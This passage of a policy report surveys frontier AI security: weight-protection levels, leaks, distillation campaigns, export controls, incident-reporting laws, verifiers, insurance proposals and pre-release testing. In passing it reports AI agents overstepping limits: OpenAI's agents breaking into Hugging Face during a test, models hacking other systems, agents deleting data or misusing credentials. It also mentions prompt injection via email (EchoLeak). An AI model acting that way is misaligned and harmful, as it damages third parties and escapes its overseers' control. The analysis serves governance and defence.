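RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) sets out a first draft of the requirements. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion. Model weights would stay in enclaves inside a network with no outside connections. Large transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted physical media, which might make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

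Developers have to start working towards SL5 years in advance because they need new buildings and chips with security features that current ones lack. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to their draft, so its timetable is good evidence that the leading developers had not reached SL5 when the draft appeared.

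### Where the leading developers stand

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, gives an outside estimate that frontier developers' security is at roughly SL3, which should stop criminals and insiders but not determined states. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, notes that developers' actual levels are not public and also relies on an estimate.

Most leading developers have published plans to protect their models' weights. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists this protection as an element shared by the policies of 12 companies. Google DeepMind's framework refers to RAND's security levels SL2, SL3 and SL4, but the Future of Life Institute (2025), which grades AI companies on safety, found that the framework didn't specify the measures for each level. Google DeepMind explained that it expected those measures to change substantially.

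Anthropic uses its own scale, so the "3" in its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) does not refer to RAND's SL3. That document describes stronger protections for weights, which the company introduced with Claude Opus 4. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the company's 2026 policy, reports that the company's security must now protect against insiders and that the policy names RAND's SL4 in its recommendations for the industry. This does not mean that Anthropic has reached SL4 itself. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic also publishes its own security goals, but describes them as "no hard commitments".

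Outsiders have checked little of this in depth. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most third-party assessments rely on public information and public products. It defines four levels of assurance for audits. The lowest matches the best current practice, and the two highest aren't yet feasible. At the lower levels, auditors must trust much of what the company tells them, and they could rule out serious deception only at the highest level.

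Some oversight is increasing. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports, and it says that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, has been able to request an outside review of these reports since April 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades developers in six areas, none of which is solely about security. No published audit appears to confirm that any leading developer meets SL3, so an insurer or customer that wants proof would have to negotiate for it.

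### Known leaks and thefts

RAND counted one certain leak of a leading model's weights by 2024, and arguably a second. In 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted it online. In January 2024, the chief executive of Mistral, a French AI company, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked one of the company's models. Both leaks came from people outside the developers who had received the weights legitimately, so stronger defences around the developers' servers wouldn't have prevented them.

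Other known cases involved trade secrets or unauthorised access rather than stolen weights. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and the software that runs them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. They could use the model, but the article doesn't report that they copied its weights.

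The small number of known thefts is only weak evidence that model weights are safe. A thief can copy the weights and leave the original in place, so the developer may never notice, and a state that stole a model would have strong reasons to keep the theft secret.

### Copying a model through its outputs

A competitor can imitate a model without stealing its weights. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong "teacher" model and trains a "student" model on the answers. Developers often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. It becomes illicit when a company secretly distils a competitor's model in violation of the model's terms of use.

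In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). By September, it had reported much larger campaigns. The daily averages below assume that "May to July" means all 92 days.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
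|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Alibaba's system made Claude write out its reasoning before answering by adding an instruction to each request. Alibaba then used the transcripts to train its Qwen models. At its peak, the campaign had nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account.

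Anthropic competes with these companies, and outsiders can't easily check its counts. But a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) supports the main accusation. It names six companies, including all those in the table except Xiaomi, and says they also targeted OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies may have relied partly on evidence from the American developers.

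Distillation produces an imitation, which may be weaker than the original. The copier also needs its own model and computers to train it. But Anthropic warns that the imitation can gain dangerous abilities even if the exchanges used to train it contain little about dangerous subjects, and that the original's safeguards don't transfer.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data these attacks collect by around 90 to 99%. After a 90% cut, a campaign the size of Alibaba's would still collect about 160,000 exchanges a day. Better defences at one developer can also lead copiers to target other models. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's model, which it thought had weaker safeguards.

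The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for accounts with unusually heavy use, sharing information between companies, and subtly altering the answers that suspected copiers receive. Altered answers could harm customers whom the developer wrongly suspects, because they wouldn't know that the answers had become less reliable.

Guarding weights is therefore only part of protecting a model. A developer could reach SL5 for its stored weights and still reveal much of the model's ability through a product that anyone can buy.

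### Critical-infrastructure designation

Governments use the term "critical infrastructure" for services, such as electricity and water, whose failure would seriously harm the country. The label's legal effect varies, and existing designations mostly cover data centres and cloud services rather than models.

| Place | What the rules cover | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A 2024 presidential memorandum lists 16 critical sectors, including information technology but not AI as a sector of its own | Few from the label itself; most duties come from other laws |
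| United Kingdom | Data centres, since September 2024 | None from the designation itself; the government introduced a bill in November 2025 to add security and reporting duties |
| EU, NIS2 Directive | Data-centre and cloud providers, mainly medium-sized and large ones | Manage security risks and give early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours |
| EU, AI Act | General-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure |

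The EU's AI Act comes closest to imposing a legal duty to protect model weights, although it doesn't classify models as critical infrastructure. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can designate other models as posing systemic risk.

Designating data centres as security-critical assets mostly addresses outages. That is useful because many companies depend on a few cloud providers, but a thief can copy a model from a data centre without interrupting its service. A government that wants to prevent theft needs rules about who can access a model's weights.

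The United States instead used export controls in June 2026. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order reportedly followed a warning that researchers had found a way around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic couldn't block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

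Two weeks later, the department let some trusted partners, including American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure, use Mythos 5. It later withdrew the controls after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

The order's legal basis was uncertain. The law firm Mayer Brown notes that the department had previously advised that remote access to cloud software wasn't an export. The firm says that requiring a licence for every foreign person in the world is unprecedented. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

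Governments could also set security rules for developers without using either label. RAND describes three possible systems: mandatory standards for developers of high-risk models, government approval for developers that sell to federal agencies, and an industry group that certifies its members. A fourth option is self-regulation, with more technical help and shared intelligence from the government.

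This kind of help may be the best argument for a government role. Private companies can interview job applicants and check their references, but Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this is enough to keep out foreign spies. They suggest classified contracts, arrangements for sharing information or new legal powers. A government could offer these without designating every large data centre.

### Government power, small firms and open models

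The June order shows the danger of giving a government this much control. Customers who had done nothing wrong lost access overnight, and the government chose which organisations got it back first. Supporters of the order can reply that the models could find and exploit unknown software flaws, so waiting might have been worse. But a law with clear thresholds, notice for customers and a right of appeal would let a government act with less disruption, and an emergency power could be reserved for cases that can't wait.

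Strict security rules could also protect large developers from competition, because these developers can afford isolated networks and special buildings, and their staff help write the standards. A threshold based on a model's capabilities would exempt small firms that rent a model or train a less capable one. But a new company trying to train a frontier model would still have to pay for much of the security before it had much revenue.

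Open-weight models raise a different problem, because their developers publish the weights on purpose. RAND says that securing particular copies no longer has any value once a model is public. A government that treated all weights as critical secrets could make publishing them impossible. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that an open letter in mid-2026 stressed the importance of open-weight models. Hugging Face had just relied on one to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents.

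Restrictions in one country would also have a limited effect. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* notes that China has embraced open-weight models and cites researchers who say this is narrowing its gap with the United States. Still, a developer can't recall a model once it has been published or stolen, which is a good reason to test models for dangerous abilities before publishing them, and to keep the weights secret only if the tests find a serious risk.

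Secrecy can hinder such tests. If only a few dozen people can access the weights, outside evaluators may have trouble checking the developer's claims. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends that security concerns not prevent safety-critical evaluations. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive information to only some auditors, at the developer's offices and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

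Some critics argue that existing security rules already cover all this, and for deployers they are mostly right. Inventories, separate accounts, logs and tested backups were standard advice long before AI agents, and APRA's complaint was largely that firms weren't applying such practices to AI. Deployers need guidance on a few new details, such as recording a model's version and instructions, more than they need a new category of asset.

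Existing rules offer less protection for weights. Thiergart and colleagues build on NIST's general catalogue of security controls but had to add requirements for AI chips, enclaves and the speed at which data can leave. Data-protection law covers customers' personal data, not a developer's trade secrets, and a contract with customers doesn't protect strangers whom a thief might attack with the model. The case for a new legal duty is therefore strongest for developers of the most capable unpublished models.

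## What do governments require, and what else has been proposed?

As of December 2026, the AI security laws in force mostly apply to developers of the largest models. A company that only uses an AI email assistant has to follow much the same data-protection and cybersecurity rules as before.

### What the law requires

| Rule | Who must comply | Main security duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
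| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Test models, report serious incidents, protect the model | 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Developers of high-risk AI systems | Make systems resist attacks | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting rules | Makers of software and connected devices | Warn authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw | 11 September 2026 |
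| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Report safety incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| New York's financial cybersecurity regulation | Banks, insurers and other firms licensed by the state's financial regulator | Control access, report incidents within 72 hours | 2017, with later additions |

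The EU's AI Act classes AI used for hiring, credit decisions and critical infrastructure as high-risk. *Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. It lists poisoned training data, tampered models and attacks on confidentiality. Prompt injection isn't listed, but it fits the general description, for example when an email takes control of an AI assistant.

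Stand-alone high-risk systems were due to comply with Article 15 from August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July moved that deadline to 2 December 2027. CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union* gives a deadline of 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery and lifts. An ordinary email assistant probably isn't high-risk, so Article 15 wouldn't apply to it even then.

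The amendment left the duties for the largest general-purpose models in place. *Article 55* requires their developers to test the models with simulated attacks, report serious incidents, and provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's higher maximum of 7% or €35 million, which CSIS cites, applies to prohibited uses of AI.

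The Act gives little detail on what "adequate" means. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that a model's outputs can change because of an attacker or for natural reasons, such as data that differ from its training data. Article 15 covers both causes, while Article 55 mentions only cybersecurity. If a general-purpose model deleted files without any attacker, its developer might not have broken the security duty but might still have to report the incident.

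Developers can show that they comply with Article 55 by following a voluntary code of practice, which is much more specific. ASIS International notes that the code requires protection against theft and unauthorised release throughout a model's life. *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) also sets deadlines for a first report, which run from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
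- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment

The developer then updates the report at least every four weeks and sends a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. The reports have to explain the root cause, including the inputs the model received and any safeguards that failed. Insurers would find this information useful, but the developer sends it to regulators. A developer that doesn't sign the code has to show another way that it complies.

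The Cyber Resilience Act applies to many more companies because it covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. After the 24-hour warning, a manufacturer must send a fuller notice within 72 hours. A manufacturer would probably have to report a flaw like EchoLeak, which let an email extract data from Microsoft's Copilot, if attackers were using it. However, the Act generally doesn't cover software that runs only as an online service, so a vendor whose assistant works entirely in a web browser may not have to report flaws under it. The Act's wider security requirements apply from December 2027.

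The United States has no general federal law on AI security. California's SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework that explains how they protect unreleased model weights. A violation can cost up to $1 million. But the law counts stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury. If a foreign state stole a developer's most valuable model and nobody was killed or injured as a result, that part of the law would not require the developer to tell California.

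Illinois passed its own frontier AI law in July 2026, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents. CSIS says that Illinois and New York also require third-party audits, but that neither state licenses the auditors or attaches legal consequences to their findings.

Financial firms have stricter duties than most companies that use AI. New York's financial regulator issued guidance in October 2024 on how its existing cybersecurity regulation applies to AI, including deepfakes and AI vendors, but the guidance added no new requirements. Federal rules give banks 36 hours to report serious computer incidents, and listed companies in any industry have four business days to disclose an incident once they decide it is material to investors. These rules apply whether a person, an ordinary program or an AI agent caused the incident.

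### Voluntary standards and promises

The UK published a voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal, including staff training, keeping track of models and data, testing, and monitoring. The standards body ETSI used the code to write a European standard, EN 304 223, with more detailed requirements. Customers can require a company to follow the standard in a contract, but following it doesn't create a legal presumption that the company complies with the EU's AI Act.

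NIST's guidance is also voluntary. Besides the draft profile and attack taxonomy described earlier, it has been adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI, with separate versions for single agents and groups of agents. Such documents can gain legal force indirectly, as they do under the Ohio safe harbour law.

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It covers only developers of frontier models and the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of oversight: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check them, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The companies also agreed to stop their models from hacking other systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed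 such incidents.

The accord creates no legal duties, although Trump called it morally binding. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord originally had no deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates the companies agreed to in December. By the end of 2026, each has to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a board committee meeting.

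These deadlines don't cover when the auditor has to finish, and they don't require the results to be made public. The companies also promised to hire auditors a month before their own minimum standards are due, so an auditor may at first have little to check them against. The promises may still have some legal effect. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies partly on the claim that the company misled the public about its safeguards, and a state could make the same claim about a company that announced an audit and never allowed one.

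### What supervisors ask of insurers

Insurance supervisors make sure that insurers can pay their claims, so they care about losses that insurers have covered without meaning to. After NotPetya, several told insurers to find and reduce this "silent cyber" exposure. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority set out its expectations in 2017 and asked insurers for action plans in 2019. New York's regulator issued similar guidance in 2021, and EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, did so in 2022. Bermuda tests its insurers against severe cyber events each year.

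Supervisors have done less about AI risks in the policies that insurers sell. EIOPA's August 2025 opinion on AI concerns insurers' own use of it, for example to set prices or handle claims. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which brings together American state regulators, adopted a model bulletin on the same subject in December 2023. CSIS notes that no equivalent national standard exists for how insurers should judge a customer's AI. An insurer could follow all this guidance and still not know how many of its policies cover a leak by a customer's AI agent.

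The release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 prompted a much faster response. Currat and colleagues list what nine financial authorities or groups of authorities had done by mid-May.

| Place | Response to Mythos |
|---|---|
| Australia | Warned that such models would make attacks more likely, faster and larger |
| Euro area | Asked banks to look for even minor flaws with existing AI tools, and to plan for severe disruption |
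| Germany | Created a division for short, targeted IT inspections and called for faster software fixes |
| Hong Kong | Began forming a public-private taskforce and planned a new test of banks' ability to recover |
| Japan | Brought authorities and firms together and called for faster software fixes |
| South Africa | Set expectations for continuous monitoring and for boards |
| Spain | Called for better quality control of new software |
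| United Kingdom | Called for action on governance, software flaws, suppliers and recovery |
| United States | A Federal Reserve governor called for regular contact with banks and a review of regulation |

These responses concern how well financial firms defend themselves. In those listed, no authority tells insurers to clarify whether their policies cover AI losses or to estimate how much the failure of a shared model would cost them. Some of the authorities, such as the European Central Bank, supervise banks rather than insurers. Faster software fixes should reduce claims from AI-enabled attacks, but not claims caused by an AI agent that misuses its own valid credentials.

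### A national AI incident database

Insurers lack data on how often AI systems fail. Trout and colleagues and CSIS both propose a voluntary database at NIST, modelled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers submit tens of thousands of reports of mistakes and near misses each year. NASA removes their names, and the FAA gives them limited protection from penalties.

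An AI incident report could include the model, the type of harm, the estimated loss, the root cause and a redacted log of the agent's actions. If a dozen companies reported that an agent had found an overly powerful access token, as happened at PocketOS, others could look for the same problem. The think tank Bruegel has proposed a public registry for the EU.

CSIS calls the database the cheapest of its four recommendations but gives no cost estimate. Most of the burden would fall on the companies that report. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that agents work in so many industries that a detailed form could become unmanageable. They suggest recording general types of agent failure and leaving the rest to existing industry systems. Some failures would also go unreported because an agent can keep running normally while producing plausible but wrong results, without anyone noticing.

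The aviation model is harder to copy than its supporters suggest. Pilots report incidents partly because the regulator that could penalise them offers them protection. A company whose agent leaked data mainly fears lawsuits and other regulators, and NIST can't protect it from either. CSIS says the voluntary database needs no legislation but should offer companies a safe harbour, though protecting them from lawsuits would almost certainly require a law.

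Voluntary reports also can't show how common a problem is, as NASA warns users of its aviation data. If 100 companies report that an agent deleted their data, the true number could be 200 or 20,000. CSIS expects the database to supply the frequency data that insurers need, but it would be better at revealing causes. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers report how many policies cover AI and what share of the premiums they spend on claims, which would help more with frequency. Both ideas were still proposals in December 2026.

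### Mandatory disclosure of severe incidents

Companies are unlikely to volunteer their most embarrassing failures, so Trout and colleagues also want governments to require them to disclose severe ones. Schwarcz and Wolff, who doubt that insurers can regulate AI, agree that governments should require standardised incident data. CSIS would start by requiring incident reports in healthcare and critical infrastructure. It wants a law that defines which incidents must be reported, sets a deadline, and keeps the reports out of lawsuits and public-records requests.

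Parts of this proposal are already law, but they leave gaps. The table shows which duties would probably apply to four events.

| Event | Likely duty to report |
|---|---|
| An email assistant leaks European customers' records | Tell the data-protection authority within 72 hours, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk |
| An agent deletes a company's database | Often none, unless the loss of personal data puts people at risk |
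| A thief copies a frontier model's weights and nobody is hurt | Report within five days under the EU code, but probably not under SB 53 |
| A developer's agents break into another company during a test | Report within five days under the EU code if the breach is serious; unclear under SB 53 |

The main gap is that the new state laws apply to developers of frontier models, while most losses that an insurer would pay for happen at companies that use AI. Trout and colleagues add that much of the data collected under the EU's AI Act will be available only to regulators. California's emergency services office must publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027, which should help a little.

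An incident report that takes 40 hours of staff time costs $4,000 at the $100 an hour assumed earlier. That adds little to the cost of a $2 million breach but is a lot to spend on a near miss, so the law needs a sensible threshold for reporting. Currat and colleagues raise a more serious objection, that reporting rules can make cyber insurance scarcer or more expensive. One likely reason is that more disclosure leads to more lawsuits and fines, which insurers may have to pay.

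Keeping the reports out of lawsuits would reduce that problem but could deprive victims of evidence. A reasonable compromise would protect the report itself but still let courts order the company to produce the underlying logs. In December 2026, the United States had state laws for frontier developers but no general federal duty to report AI incidents.

### Licensed independent verifiers

An insurer can't easily see how a customer has set up its AI. Fathom, a nonprofit, developed the idea of the independent verification organisation, a licensed body that checks AI systems against measurable standards. A system that passes gets some legal advantage. CSIS recommends the idea in a paper that Fathom funded.

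Connecticut enacted a pilot in June 2026 that lets the state license up to five verifiers from 1 July 2027. The state will decide which harms the verifiers should prevent, and the verifiers will write the technical tests. Participation is voluntary, but a company can use a successful verification as evidence in court.

Ohio's House Bill 628 would offer a stronger reward. A court would presume that a verified company wasn't liable for the type of harm the verifier had checked. A victim could overcome the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of serious misconduct, such as lying to the verifier. Suppose a verifier approved the email assistant's protection against data leaks, and a carelessly chosen setting later exposed a customer's records. The customer would probably lose a lawsuit, even if she proved the carelessness. The bill was still in committee in August 2026.

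*The Great American AI Act*, a June 2026 discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would make verification compulsory for the largest AI developers. According to CSIS, companies that develop cutting-edge models and have annual revenue above $500 million would have to hire a licensed verifier within a year and again every six months. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license the verifiers and receive $100 million a year. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

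The draft would also block state laws on AI development for three years, so the Illinois and New York rules might lose effect before the federal system had been shown to work. As a discussion draft, it has no legal force.

Gabriel Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, much as banks chose and paid the agencies that rated risky mortgage bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that the verifiers would need a public licence, whereas nobody supervised the rating agencies. That overstates the difference, because Congress gave the Securities and Exchange Commission power to oversee the agencies in 2006. American regulators had also given certain agencies' ratings official status since the 1970s, which made the ratings more valuable without making them accurate.

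CSIS's better reply is that the rules would stop verifiers' staff from owning shares in, or working for, the companies they check. But a developer with five verifiers to choose from can still pick the most lenient. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contract terms to discourage this, waiting periods before auditors take jobs with developers, and a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They modelled that body on the one that has overseen American financial auditors since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. A government agency could also assign verifiers and charge developers a fee, so that developers could not choose their own.

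### A deadline for ending silent AI

Trout and colleagues want regulators to tell insurers to end silent AI cover by a set date, as Lloyd's did for silent cyber. Every policy would then state whether it includes or excludes AI losses. A regulator could do this without new legislation, and most of the cost would come from rewriting policies.

CSIS's version is weaker in one respect. Insurers would declare for each type of policy whether AI risks are covered, excluded or "silently covered". An insurer that chose "silently covered" would disclose the ambiguity without resolving it, which would help regulators more than a customer with a disputed claim.

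CSIS also proposes that the NAIC convene state and federal officials to map which losses insurers now exclude and recommend limits on those exclusions. It criticises W. R. Berkley's exclusion for applying to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a company could lose its cover because a plaintiff's lawyer mentioned AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm. Verisk said in July 2026 that it was considering new exclusions for AI agents, so a common recommendation could come in time for the next standard wording.

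The biggest risk is that insurers would meet the deadline by excluding AI. Many companies would then lose cover they might have had under a silent policy. CSIS accepts that this would happen in some cases but expects companies to buy new cover once they see the gap. That worked fairly well for silent cyber, but replacement AI cover is still scarce, so a deadline should allow time for new products to appear.

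The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey doubt that the market needs this much help. They argue that existing policies already pay some AI claims and that a separate market for AI insurance will develop, as one did for cyber insurance. Even if they are right, customers would benefit from knowing sooner what their policies cover.

A deadline also wouldn't settle every dispute. A cyber policy could state that it covers AI but still pay only for "unauthorized access", which would leave the dispute about the malicious email unresolved. To resolve it, insurers would have to say whether the policy pays when the customer's own agent leaks or deletes data. No insurance regulator appears to have set such a deadline by December 2026.

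### Compulsory insurance

A developer that can't pay for the harm it causes has less reason to prevent it. Trout and Weil would therefore require frontier developers to carry insurance. Brundage and colleagues suggest a milder rule, under which governments would buy AI only from frontier companies whose insurance explicitly covers AI risks. A company could still decline that coverage if it gave up the government contract.

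Car insurance is the usual precedent for compulsory insurance. Massachusetts began requiring it in 1927, and every state except New Hampshire eventually followed. But car accidents are frequent, and each is small enough for insurers to cover, unlike the catastrophes that a frontier model might cause.

Compulsory insurance also lets insurers decide whether an activity can continue. CSIS gives the example of oil tankers, which need liability insurance to dock at most major ports. In 2012, the United States and its allies cut Iran's oil exports sharply by denying its tankers that insurance. If a law required $1 billion of AI cover and insurers offered only $500 million, the law would amount to a ban. Some people might want a ban on the most dangerous models, but a legislature should decide that openly.

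A large developer could easily afford the premiums that insurers mentioned to Trout, but a start-up might not be able to. Requiring only a small amount of coverage would be easier to meet but would do little about catastrophes. In 2020, the European Parliament proposed compulsory insurance for high-risk AI, with compensation capped at €2 million for death or injury. The European Commission left compulsory insurance out of its 2022 liability proposal, which it later withdrew.

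China is trying to increase the supply of insurance. In guidelines issued in March 2026, four government bodies named AI as a priority for specialised insurance and called for national risk reserves. CSIS reports that technology insurance premiums in China grew about 44% in 2025. The guidelines could make cover easier to buy, but cheap state-supported cover might also weaken the incentive to be careful.

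No country appears to require frontier developers to carry insurance specifically for AI catastrophes.

### Outside security testing of frontier models

Developers know more about their models' hacking abilities than anyone else, but they profit from releasing the models. Outside testers could find dangerous abilities or weak safeguards before the public gets access. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system for such testing. Newsday reports that the federal government can examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release.

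Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that some operators of critical infrastructure can also get early access, and that earlier drafts had allowed 90 days. This access could let a power company find and fix flaws before criminals can use the same model. A month may not be enough, since companies often take weeks to install a fix that already exists.

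The main drawback for a developer is the delay. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Trump had postponed signing a similar order because he worried that it could weaken America's technological lead. A developer that submits its model may also lose customers to one that doesn't, which is a good argument for making the tests compulsory for every model above the same threshold.

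Critics also object to the secrecy of the government's review. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to share its framework with Congress and the public. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether the government treats competitors equally or what it means for a model to pass. The government could publish its general procedure and keep the details of dangerous flaws secret.

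Europe has gone further. Article 55 of the EU AI Act already requires developers to test the largest models with simulated attacks. The EU's code of practice expects them to use independent outside evaluators or explain why they qualify for an exception.

Testing a model before release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents broke in during an internal test. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that auditors examine how a company uses its models internally, as well as its products. The White House accord also covers models during training, but it lets each company choose its own auditor and sets no minimum depth for the audit.

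### How the proposals compare

The six proposals address different failures, so adopting one wouldn't remove the need for the others.

| Proposal | Main failure it addresses | Status in December 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| National incident database | Missing data on causes | Proposal | Companies may not report, and reports can't show how common failures are |
| Mandatory disclosure | Missing data on severe failures | Law for some developers in the EU and some US states | Misses many failures at companies that use AI |
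| Licensed verifiers | Hidden controls | Connecticut pilot due in July 2027; federal draft | Companies may choose lenient verifiers |
| Deadline for silent AI | Unclear wording | Proposal | Insurers may respond with exclusions |
| Compulsory insurance | Weak incentives | Proposal | Insurers offer too little cover for catastrophes |
| Outside testing | Hidden controls and dangerous abilities | Required in part in the EU; voluntary in the US | Tests before release miss accidents during development |
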